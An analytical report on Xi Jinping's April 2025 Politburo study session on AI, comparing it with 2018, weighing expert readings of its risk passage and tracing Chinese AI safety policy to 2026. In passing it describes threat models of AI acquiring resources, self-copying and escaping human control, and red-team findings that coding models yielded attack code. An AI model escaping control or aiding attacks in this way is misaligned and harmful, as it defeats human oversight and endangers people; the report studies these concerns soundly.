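# Xi Jinping's April 2025 Politburo study session on AI: what it signalled about safety and self-reliance

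## What was the April 2025 study session, and what did Xi say?

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party held a study session on artificial intelligence (AI), its first on the subject since October 2018. At these regular meetings, the Politburo hears an expert lecture on one policy topic, and then Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, speaks. Xi called for self-reliance (自立自强), meaning that China should build key technologies such as chips and basic software without depending on foreign suppliers. He also spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems to monitor AI, give early warning of risks and respond to emergencies. The state news agency Xinhua published the official summary, or readout, on 26 April.

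Analysts outside China disagree about how to read Xi's remarks on risk. Some think he was worried about catastrophe, for example from AI-assisted weapons or systems that people can no longer control. Others think he was concerned with public order and state security, or that he said little that was new. All of them rely on the same short text, which has only two sentences on the subject in Chinese.

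### How a study session works

The Politburo, headed by Xi, is a body of about two dozen senior party leaders that gives direction to ministries and provinces. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, set up the study sessions soon after he became general secretary in 2002, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Under Xi, the Politburo has held one about every six weeks, according to a note by the translator Ben Murphy in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the English translation of the readout published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The AI session was the twentieth since the current Politburo took office in October 2022.

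Each study session covers a topic that the general secretary considers a priority. Party functionaries pick an expert, usually an academic, and work with them on the lecture until it suits the leader's purposes. One professor, who lectured on historical materialism in 2013, said he prepared for more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. The meeting lasts about two hours, most of which goes to the lecture. A discussion follows, and Xi closes with a speech, which Xinhua summarises for the public.

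A session rehearsed this much is a poor place to try out a new idea. The ChinaTalk contributor says the sessions usually settle and broadcast the leader's view on a policy that is already taking shape. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the April session, adds that Xi uses them to tell both industry and the bureaucracy what he prefers. Officials do reuse language from the sessions. In 2021, for example, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology quoted a 2019 study session in its guidance on blockchain.

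Occasionally a session comes shortly before something more dramatic. The Politburo studied "governance of military affairs" in July 2023, and by that December the leadership had ousted nine generals. But the blockchain session is more typical. Its readout supplied language, and the policy came two years later. A readout is therefore good evidence of what Xi wants officials to hear, but weaker evidence that he has changed course.

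### The setting in April 2025

Gao Wen of Peking University lectured at the 2018 session. China's government had published its New Generation AI Development Plan the year before, with targets up to 2030, and officials presumably learned at the session how to interpret it.

By 2025, the United States and its allies had spent more than two years restricting China's access to advanced semiconductors to slow its progress. The Chinese startup DeepSeek had also released models in December 2024 and January 2025 that impressed specialists abroad and drew the attention of the top leadership. Trivium China's *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), a consultancy's note from the following Monday, credits DeepSeek with pushing AI to the top of the technology agenda. The timing fits if planning began in January and took three months, but that is an inference from the dates,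 and the readout does not name DeepSeek.

The lecturer this time was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its former president. He is an engineer who specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition and has moved increasingly into robotics and industrial automation. He took his doctorate at Keio University in Japan in the early 1980s, later served as a chief scientist in the 863 Program (a long-running state programme for strategic technologies), and led the creation of one of China's first experimental undergraduate degrees in AI.

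Zheng's public comments, as ChinaTalk reports them, are similar to Xi's. In 2016 he urged China to pursue basic research and applications together. He has called AI a double-edged sword, noted that past technologies have caused disasters, and wanted philosophers and lawyers to help with the risks. He has also warned scientists against hype. Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the choice of Zheng, but given how the party prepares these lectures, he was there to present what Xi expected to hear.

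### The readout, paragraph by paragraph

The official topic was "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, which puts the two on an equal footing. Xinhua's Chinese headline left out supervision and listed self-reliance first, then an orientation toward applications, then "healthy and orderly" development. Its English headline, *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), also leaves out self-reliance and applications, although both appear in the article's third paragraph.

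Xi's remarks fill six paragraphs. In the first, he called AI a "strategic technology" at the front of a new industrial revolution and credited the party leadership with a leap in China's overall strength. He then conceded "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and in key core technologies. That admission is missing from CSET's translation but appears in the full bilingual text, *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Without it, it is unclear which gaps Xi means in his next instruction, to face the gaps squarely. He ended the paragraph by asking for better mechanisms of AI supervision and for China to hold the initiative in both development and governance.

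The second paragraph addresses those weaknesses. Xi said China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools to gain an advantage in AI. He wanted it to concentrate its resources on high-end chips and foundational software, and to build a system of AI hardware and software that works together and is 自主可控, which translators render in several ways. He also wanted AI to change how scientists do research and so speed up discovery in every field.

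Xi then turned from weaknesses to strengths: plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to apply AI and a very large market. He said companies should lead innovation, working with universities, research institutes and users, and should upgrade traditional industries and open up new ones. The state should plan computing infrastructure as a whole and make data easier to share.

The fourth paragraph lists policy tools, including intellectual property rules, taxes, government procurement and access to public facilities. Xi asked for AI education at every stage of schooling and for better career support and evaluation of researchers. He also told officials to make good use of science and technology finance, a meaning the newsletter Sinocism conveys. CSET translates the Chinese idiom too literally, as doing a good job of "writing S&T financing documents".

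Xi's fifth topic was risk. He said AI brings unprecedented opportunities as well as unprecedented risks and challenges. The Chinese text uses 前所未有 ("never had before") for the opportunities and 前所未遇 ("never met before") for the risks. In his second sentence, he said officials should understand where AI is heading and speed up work on laws, regulations, policies, application standards and ethical rules. He also said they should build systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response (the monitoring formula, for short), and ensure that AI is "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

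Xi named no particular risk in this passage and gave no ministry a task or a deadline. The passage takes up two of the nineteen sentences of reported remarks in the Chinese text. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, point out in the DigiChina forum that a paragraph devoted to safety is unusual in a document of this rank, where the subject often gets a sentence or two. Since this passage is also only two sentences long, it is unusual more for being a separate paragraph than for its length.

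Xi ended with international cooperation. He said AI could be an "international public good", a phrase with a history in AI diplomacy. He promised to help developing countries build their technological capabilities, and urged governments to align their strategies, rules and technical standards so that a global framework could form soon. The Chinese text specifies a framework with broad consensus, a qualification that CSET omits.

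Xi's reported remarks omit some topics that a reader in 2025 might have expected. Helen Toner of CSET observes in the DigiChina forum that they do not mention generative AI, large language models, agents or artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work).

### What changed from 2018

The table sets the 2025 readout against the one from 2018. It follows the comparisons that the ChinaTalk contributor and the DigiChina specialists made.

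| Subject | 2018 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall aim | Healthy development of AI | Healthy and orderly development, in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction | Mostly repeated |
| China's position | Weak in basic research and core technology, strong in data and market size | The same | Repeated, with more detail |
| Standard for AI | 安全、可靠、可控 | 安全、可靠、可控 | Repeated word for word |
| Purpose of research | Oriented toward needs and problems | Oriented toward applications, now in the headline | Sharpened |
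| Industry | Integrate research with industry | The same, plus a call for "strategic emerging" and "future" industries | Sharpened |
| AI in science | No counterpart reported | AI should lead a change in how research works | New |
| Scale of the risks | Not called unprecedented | "Unprecedented" | New |
| Response to the risks | No monitoring formula | Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | New |
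| International cooperation | Absent | A full paragraph | New |

The economic programme is largely the same as in 2018. The change from "needs" to "applications" slightly shifts the emphasis from inventing new technology to spreading what already exists, and its place in the headline shows officials that Xi is serious about it.

Most of the new material concerns risk and foreign relations, though some of it had precedents. According to Wagner and Zhou, Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as unprecedented, and the exact wording of the monitoring formula was new. But similar mechanisms were already in China's 2021 ethics guidelines for AI and the February 2025 revision of the national emergency response plan. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee that sets long-term reforms, had also called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The difference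 in April 2025 was that Xi himself asked for mechanisms that had previously been outlined in lower-ranking documents, and did so in more specific terms than the plenum had used.

### Two words that are hard to translate

Part of the dispute over the risk passage comes from the word 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for food safety, national security and cybersecurity. When Xi asks for AI that is 安全, he may mean that it should not cause accidents, that enemies should not be able to attack it, or that it should not endanger the state.

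The three Chinese terms in Xi's formula were the same in 2018 and 2025, but their English translations differ. DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, rendered the 2018 formula as "secure, reliable, and controllable". In 2025, CSET used "safety" for the word DigiChina had translated as "secure". A reader comparing the two translations could wrongly conclude that Xi had moved from security to safety.

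"Controllable" (可控) causes a different confusion, because it appears twice in the readout with different meanings. In the paragraph on chips, it is part of the phrase 自主可控, and the concern is that a foreign government could cut China off from hardware and software. Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, explains that the plain meaning of 自主 here is independence from troublesome foreign dependencies or interference. Sinocism's translation, "independent, controllable", is clearer than CSET's "autonomously controllable", which sounds like a remark about autonomous machines.

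In the risk paragraph, the thing to be controlled is AI itself. Xi did not specify who should control it, and the phrase could cover both an engineer's ability to shut a system down and a censor's power over its output. Only this second mention of control could be relevant to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Even so, it is weak evidence of a new worry, since Xi had used the same words in 2018.

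### What remains unpublished

Everything above comes from a summary by Xinhua, the state news agency. Zheng's lecture, his recommendations to the Politburo and the discussion that followed have not been published. The summary mentions no specific danger, though Xi or Zheng may have described one.

The party sometimes publishes Xi's study-session speeches later, and the published text can be quite specific. *Qiushi*, its main theoretical journal, carried his January 2026 speech to a session on the industries of the future about four months after he gave it. In that speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业*, Xi (2026) repeated the monitoring formula and listed the dangers it should address: loss of control of technology, breaches of ethics and misuse of data. He was speaking of emerging industries in general, so he may not have given the same list in April 2025, but it suggests how detailed a full text of the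 AI speech might be.

*Qiushi* does not appear to have printed that speech. In July 2026, 党建网, a website under the party's Propaganda Department, was still quoting the April remarks in the exact words of the readout in *学习语｜让人工智能成为促进共同繁荣、维护共同安全的一个重要动力源* (2026), a selection of Xi's statements on AI. The most likely place for a fuller version is an official collection of party documents that went on sale on 3 December 2026. It covers March 2024 to October 2025 and contains 41 texts by Xi, according to Xinhua's announcement, *《二十大以来重要文献选编》中册出版发行* (2026). Of its 86 documents, 16 had not been published before. Xinhua's guide to the main contents, *《二十大以来重要文献选编》中册主要篇目介绍* (2026), shows that the collection includes Xi's speeches to earlier study sessions on employment, party governance and culture. It is not yet clear whether it also includes the one on AI.

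## Did Xi signal worry about catastrophic risk, or about self-reliance and social stability?

Xi's clearest concern in the readout was self-reliance. He named specific technologies he wanted China to build, including high-end chips and foundational software, but did not name the dangers he wanted it to avoid. His language on risk was still stronger than before, and specialists disagree about why.

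### Worry about powerful AI

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, makes the boldest claim, calling the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date" in the DigiChina forum. He thinks the leadership sees substantial risks from powerful models. He also thinks the passage lends credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. CnAISDA launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

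The anonymous ChinaTalk contributor thinks Xi's remarks resemble CnAISDA's documents. Papers that the association circulated in Paris proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans. About ten weeks later, Xi called for early warning of AI risks. The contributor concludes that the party's top leaders now listen to safety-minded experts such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, both of Tsinghua University. Yao, a Turing Award winner, has received a personal letter of praise from Xi. Xue, a scholar of technology policy, has lectured at three study sessions. In 2023 both men co-authored a paper warning that unchecked AI could end in human extinction.

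So the scientists could plausibly have influenced Xi. But Xue's most recent lecture to the Politburo, in 2019, was on emergency management, where "early warning" is a common term. Xi could have taken the phrase from there without thinking of extinction.

Singer's other textual clue is weaker. He traces Xi's description of AI as a public good to a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The ChinaTalk contributor finds the influence plausible but points out that the scientists were describing AI safety as a public good, while Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a paragraph about helping poorer countries acquire it.

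Singer's case has better support in what Chinese leaders and party media had said over the previous year. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) recounts that the July 2024 Third Plenum put AI safety in a passage on disasters and public health, close to a call for "monitoring, early warning" and control of biological risks. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, urged research on the safety and controllability of large general-purpose models. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, told the World Economic Forum that unchecked AI competition was a "gray rhino", meaning a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) notes that top officials seldom use that label.

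This makes it more likely that Xi's stronger language reflected a real change of mood, but it does not show which dangers he had in mind. An official explainer on the plenum mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention extreme risks. Singer himself describes China's AI safety movement as a minority in technology policy circles. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper on CnAISDA calls its creation a significant victory for people who warn of catastrophe, but leaves open how much influence CnAISDA has in China.

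### Stronger emphasis, but no named danger

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI are more cautious. They agree that the word "unprecedented" suggests greater concern, but conclude that Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position. They consider it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

Their reason is that Chinese specialists were already discussing catastrophic risks from AI, even though the regulations in force dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias. In January 2025 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, published a draft plan that proposed a guide to preventing loss of control over AI. In February Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, argued in a party-run journal that existential risk from AI belonged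 on the national security agenda.

Ten days before the study session, the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in *Qiushi*. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*, AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. He thought such technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and how societies are governed. He also complained that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop latecomers from catching up.

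The lack of a named danger is hard to dismiss as the usual vagueness of readouts, as a defender of Singer might, because this readout is specific in other respects. It mentions chips, procurement and tax policy, and even the risk passage is fairly precise about the mechanisms officials should build. Either Xi and his drafters had not settled which AI dangers mattered most, or they preferred not to name them publicly.

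Wagner and Zhou's reading fits the text best, but partly because they claim so little. It does not explain why Xi took a stronger tone in April 2025, and it would be compatible with almost any later Chinese policy.

### Chips and adoption first

Paul Triolo considers the passage on chips and software the important one. He calls it a direct response to what Chinese leaders probably see as "an existential threat from falling behind on AI development". He also points to the AI Diffusion Framework, a planned American rule that he expected to give Washington a veto over where other countries deploy advanced AI.

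The chip problem was pressing that month. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report from a German research institute on China, says that in 2024 Nvidia sold more than a million of its H20 chips, which were designed to comply with export controls, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require licences for H20 exports to China, which it would refuse by default. Sinocism called the study session more bad news for Nvidia in China.

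The Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’* connects the session with the Politburo's regular meeting that day, which described an "international economic and trade struggle". It interprets Xi's remarks as preparation for a long confrontation with the United States and mentions the risk systems in half a sentence.

Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, puts more weight on the call for applications. She connects it to a concept Xi introduced in 2020, that economic value should guide research priorities. She argues that China thinks it can win the competition with the United States by putting AI to use rather than by racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). As evidence, she notes that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reform and wider access to computing power and data rather than concentrating its resources on a few chosen AGI companies.

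Helen Toner is most struck by how little the message had changed despite large changes in the technology. She infers from the absence of language models and AGI from the message that the leadership does not want to emphasise them, at least in front of an outside audience. She does not think the leadership is unaware of them, and Xi's visit four days after the session to a Shanghai start-up accelerator with a strong focus on large models supports her view.

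Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute thinks Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI, provided that it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. She doubts some observers' assumption that the party would never allow a superhuman intelligence it could not control. Her evidence is that Xi used the phrase "paradigm shift", which foreign AI developers use for leaps in capability. This evidence is weak because Xi was describing a shift in how scientists do research.

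A later Jamestown Foundation (2025) analysis gives her more support. It argues that the party-state pursues frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption together and expects each to help the other. Costigan and Loke may also disagree less than they seem to, since a government can decline to race for AGI and still welcome it if it arrives.

Most of the readout is about self-reliance and adoption, but those topics don't account for most of what was new in it. If the session was only about chips and adoption, it is unclear why Xi added the word "unprecedented" and the monitoring formula.

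### Public order and the party's security

No analyst appears to have argued in print that the risk passage of April 2025 was really about social stability. The European Values Center's *China Cyberspace Powered by AI* comes closest, but it is commenting on a different study session, held in November 2025 on internet governance. It asserts that "AI safety" in China means protecting the regime, political stability and socialist values, not protecting users. In 2023, AP's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* linked a meeting that Xi chaired that May to possible "social and political harms".

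The documents provide grounds for applying this view to April 2025. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, Singer and Matt Sheehan describe content control as the top priority of the rules China drew up between 2020 and 2022. The 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, for instance, required platforms to promote "positive energy".

When ChatGPT appeared, regulators loosened their approach but kept the same concern. Under measures from 2023, companies must register a generative AI model and pass a security assessment if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) concludes that existing rules mainly address content and security harms, not catastrophe. As Chinese regulators enforce it, "AI safety" therefore largely means preventing those harms.

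Xi had also spoken about AI at a study session on public safety and policing on 28 February 2025, eight weeks before the AI session. The full text is in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security* (2025). He put political security first, defining it as the security of the regime, its institutions and its ideology, and he wanted more neighbourhood security forces. Because he discussed AI in that setting, the session supports the interpretation that he was worried about social stability.

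But Xi's placement of AI suggests otherwise. He listed it under 公共安全 (public safety, or public security), alongside disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, rather than under political security, which he covered in the previous sentence.

Sheehan makes the same argument about the 2024 plenum. He is confident that its AI safety clause did not refer to generative AI content, because the party dealt with that in a separate section. CSET's translation of the November 2025 readout shows that the party later devoted a study session to online content. Concern with stability explains the rules Chinese companies faced in April 2025 much better than it explains where the leadership places AI safety in its most authoritative documents.

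### An AI emergency

Xi's monitoring formula uses the standard terms of Chinese disaster management. The National People’s Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2007) already had a chapter called "Monitoring and Early Warning". The version that the National People’s Congress (2024) adopted in June 2024 covers four phases:

1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
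3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

Xi asked for the second and third of these and applied them to AI. TC260 had already issued a draft guide on emergency response for generative AI services in December 2024. The monitoring formula therefore looks more like an instruction to bring AI into a system that officials already know than an idea taken from the scientists who warn of extinction.

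The system does not show which hazard Xi feared, because officials would use the same phases for a flood as for a riot. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and public security incidents, according to a newsletter on China's legislature (Changhao, 2024). The 2024 revision also requires governments to correct false information that could affect social stability.

The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 is more informative because it names AI. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that it lists AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and they infer from this that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risk. They define catastrophic risk as harm on the scale of a major natural disaster, with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

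The Chinese text, published by Xinhua, supports a more modest conclusion. AI appears once, at the end of a long list of things for officials to monitor. The list includes earthquakes and epidemics, but also plant pests and unusual financial movements. The plan's examples of actual emergencies include nuclear accidents and cybersecurity incidents, but not AI. The plan makes the internet regulator responsible for cybersecurity emergencies but gives no agency an equivalent task for AI.

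Two features of the plan do support Zhang and colleagues' argument. The plan governs the central leadership's response to the most serious class of emergency, and under it officials should escalate quickly when an extreme event is unlikely but very dangerous. The plan is good evidence that the leadership saw AI as a possible source of public emergencies, not only of unwelcome speech. It does not show that anyone had planned for AI-assisted weapons or loss of control.

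Some of the disagreement also comes from what "catastrophic" means. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, an AI-assisted cyberattack could qualify if it did enough damage. An official might worry about such an attack without thinking about human extinction.

### The choice of lecturer

The ChinaTalk contributor sees Zheng Nanning's selection as a sign of concern because Zheng had spoken publicly about AI's dangers, as had Gao Wen, who lectured in 2018. To the contributor, Xi's chosen experts seem closer to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who warn of catastrophe, than to Yann LeCun, another pioneer, who is sceptical of such warnings.

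The comparison is weak for Gao. He co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an AI able to improve itself would lead to catastrophe unless people took countermeasures, but it came out three years after his lecture, so it cannot be why the party chose him. In 2024 he still described AGI as a distant possibility.

Concordia AI and Toner draw nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng's research in computer vision. To them, his selection suggests that the Politburo was interested in AI broadly rather than frontier models especially. Concordia AI also finds that he has rarely discussed large models in public.

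Zheng's own account of the field doesn't fully support either reading. He has named three great challenges for AI, the last of which is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their situation. He presents machine self-awareness as a research goal, while many people who fear losing control of AI would consider it a danger. His work on robots and industrial automation fits the readout's emphasis on applications very well. That is reason enough for the party to have picked him, so his views on risk are poor evidence of Xi's.

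### Controllable by whom?

The word "controllable" is poor evidence too, even in the risk passage, where it refers to AI rather than supply chains. Sheehan judges that when senior leaders used the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" in earlier years, they mostly meant that China should be secure and have sovereign control of the technology, not that the systems should be technically safe. In a July 2026 DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among the term's possible meanings.

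Concordia AI reads the formula more generously, and took Chen Yixin's repetition of it in his *Qiushi* essay to suggest concern about loss of control. A stock phrase is not enough evidence for that, especially since the party had a clearer one. An expert committee under the science ministry wrote in 2021 that AI should always be "under human control", and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used nearly the same words in October 2023. The April readout does not include this wording, though the omission does not prove that Xi had lost interest in the idea.

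### Where the readings conflict

The readings are mostly compatible. Triolo and Loke describe Xi's priorities, while Singer, Wagner and Zhou ask how seriously he took the risks. A leader can urgently want domestic chips and also fear what people will do with them. Chinese officials also do not treat self-reliance and risk as separate subjects. Sheehan quotes a saying from the party that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. An essay from a think tank close to the security authorities, summarised by Concordia AI, counts falling behind other countries as an AI risk, alongside social disruption and help with weapons of mass destruction.

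If AI safety in China means only the safety of the regime, then Singer is wrong, and so are Zhang and colleagues. The public safety documents of February 2025 are evidence against that view, but not against the milder claim that stability was one of several worries. Singer and Toner also disagree about whether the leadership's thinking had changed with the technology. Singer relies on what was new in the risk passage, while Toner relies on what the whole readout left out, and the published text is not enough to settle who is right.

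Xi asked for both development and supervision but did not say which should give way if they conflicted. It is therefore unclear what he would do if, for example, a safety test showed that a leading Chinese model should be held back while American companies pressed ahead.

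## What did China do afterwards, and which reading does it support?

In spring 2025, analysts disagreed about what Xi's words on risk would lead to. Scott Singer predicted "imminent regulatory action" in the DigiChina forum because Xi had asked for specific mechanisms. Wagner and Zhou were doubtful because the bodies that write China's AI standards already had detailed work plans. Their own organisation, Concordia AI, was slightly more hopeful, writing in its newsletter that the speech might point to faster work on safety rules. The anonymous ChinaTalk contributor preferred to wait for actions. The Third Plenum's promise of AI safety oversight had produced little by then except CnAISDA, which the contributor considered mostly a talk shop for dealing with foreigners.

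By December 2026, Wagner and Zhou's reading looked the most accurate. Chinese officials had published a good deal about AI safety, including loss of control, but most of it was guidance, and much of it continued work that began before Xi spoke. The rules they enforced still dealt mainly with content.

| Date | Official step | Legal force | Under way before April 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Yes, first version in September 2024 |
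| September 2025 | Emergency response guide for generative AI | Guidance | Yes, draft in December 2024 |
| October 2025 | Cybersecurity Law amendment | Law, but no new duties for AI developers | Unclear for the AI clause |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Joint guidelines from regulators | Unclear |
| September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Policy document | Yes, as the third version of the 2024 framework |
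| November 2026 | Plan for laws covering AI's whole life cycle | None yet | Yes, the cabinet announced an AI law in 2023 |

### Guidance and law in 2025

TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in mid-September 2025, together with China's computer emergency response centre. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it lists nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures. Companies do not have to follow the framework, but it matters because the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the work, and experts from Alibaba, Huawei and leading laboratories contributed. TC260 also tends to turn its frameworks into standards quickly. Ten days after the release, it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks.

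TC260 had already warned in the first version, in 2024, that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In version 2.0, TC260 added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It recommended that people keep the final say at critical stages and have circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

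The treatment of misuse was newer. TC260 warned that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed that developers leave sensitive material out of their training data. It also said that a flaw in an open-source model, which anyone can download and modify, could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. Its only remedy for these open-source risks was to assess more carefully how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

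Framework 2.0 is good evidence that the experts who advise China's regulators took catastrophic risk seriously. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese explainer that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations. But the framework is weak evidence for Singer's view of the April session, because the body that published it had already described a machine takeover seven months before Xi spoke.

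TC260's emergency response guide, which followed on 22 September, matches Xi's monitoring formula more closely. Under the guide, a company that offers generative AI prepares a response team and runs drills. It then monitors the model's inputs and outputs in real time, with automatic alerts. If something goes wrong, the company classifies the incident, contains it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model), notifies regulators and later reviews it. Zhang and colleagues report that the guide has ten categories of incident, taken from an existing cybersecurity standard, and four levels of severity.

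The levels depend on the importance of the affected services or data, the business losses and the harm to society. An example of the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and one of the second-highest is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, describes the guide as part of an effort to do what Xi asked for in April, and notes that it mentions AI-driven cyberattacks only briefly and loss of control not at all. Officials therefore described AI emergencies in terms close to the social-stability reading. TC260's draft came before the session, so it is unclear whether Xi's speech changed the pace or the content.

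On 28 October, China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law and gave AI its own article for the first time. In it, the state promises to support AI research and the supply of data and computing power, to improve ethical rules, and to strengthen risk monitoring and security oversight. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, and it creates no new obligations for developers. In the six months after the session, this was the closest China came to the regulation Singer had predicted.

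Government advisers also disagreed about how urgent the extreme risks were. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. It judged the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. It was more worried about code. In its tests of 15 Chinese open-source coding models, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

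Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's rules mainly address content and security harms, which fits the evidence above. Even the technical standard for generative AI that China issued in April 2025, which covers 31 types of risk, concentrates on content, discrimination, fair commercial conduct, individual rights and reliability. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and make developers of frontier AI commit in advance to safety measures. They would have little reason to recommend these requirements if Xi's speech had already led to them.

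### Voluntary work and CnAISDA

Chinese organisations went further on catastrophic risk in voluntary work. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for developers of general-purpose models. It sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line for biology is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers would estimate a model's abilities before building it, test it before release and monitor it afterwards.

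This is early warning as safety researchers use the term, but neither organisation can compel a company to adopt it. Concordia AI also has a stake in the debate, because it advocates such measures as well as commenting on Chinese policy.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, signatories accepted an updated text that also covered misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. CnAISDA convened the conference session, which is the clearest example of its role in domestic safety policy.

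CnAISDA was otherwise mainly a way for China to take part in international discussions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that it had its address at Tsinghua University and, unlike its British and American counterparts, did not appear to test models itself, though several of its members did. Singer and his co-authors found its leaders' claim to have government support credible, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. It is also unclear whether CnAISDA has gained more power since. The Reuters report of September 2026 on China's preparations for loss of control does not mention it.

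Developers published little about safety until late 2026. Only 3.6% of 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer, according to an analysis cited in Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That autumn, Tencent released an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Thorbecke attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure at home. The change came about a year and a half after the study session, so the session is unlikely to have been the main cause.

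### Xi's July 2026 speech

Xi said more about AI risk on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government published this speech in full, as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). The second of its four main points was that AI should be "secure and controllable".

In Shanghai, Xi reused much of the wording from the April 2025 study session, including the monitoring formula and the list of laws, policies, application standards and ethical rules. In April he had told officials to speed up work on these, whereas in Shanghai he told an international audience that China was continuously improving them.

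In April, the monitoring systems were meant to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". In July, Xi said they should also prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI "always under human control". The April text had not specified who should control AI. But Chinese diplomats had used similar language since 2023, and a vice foreign minister told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that humans should control AI at all times.

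Near the end, Xi called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS writes in the July 2026 DigiChina forum that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She does not think it shows that he shares the international safety community's concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. However, she takes his distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as a possible sign of concern about flaws in the models themselves. But an essay published the day before in the party's main theoretical journal gave human control a wider meaning, which included preserving human judgement.

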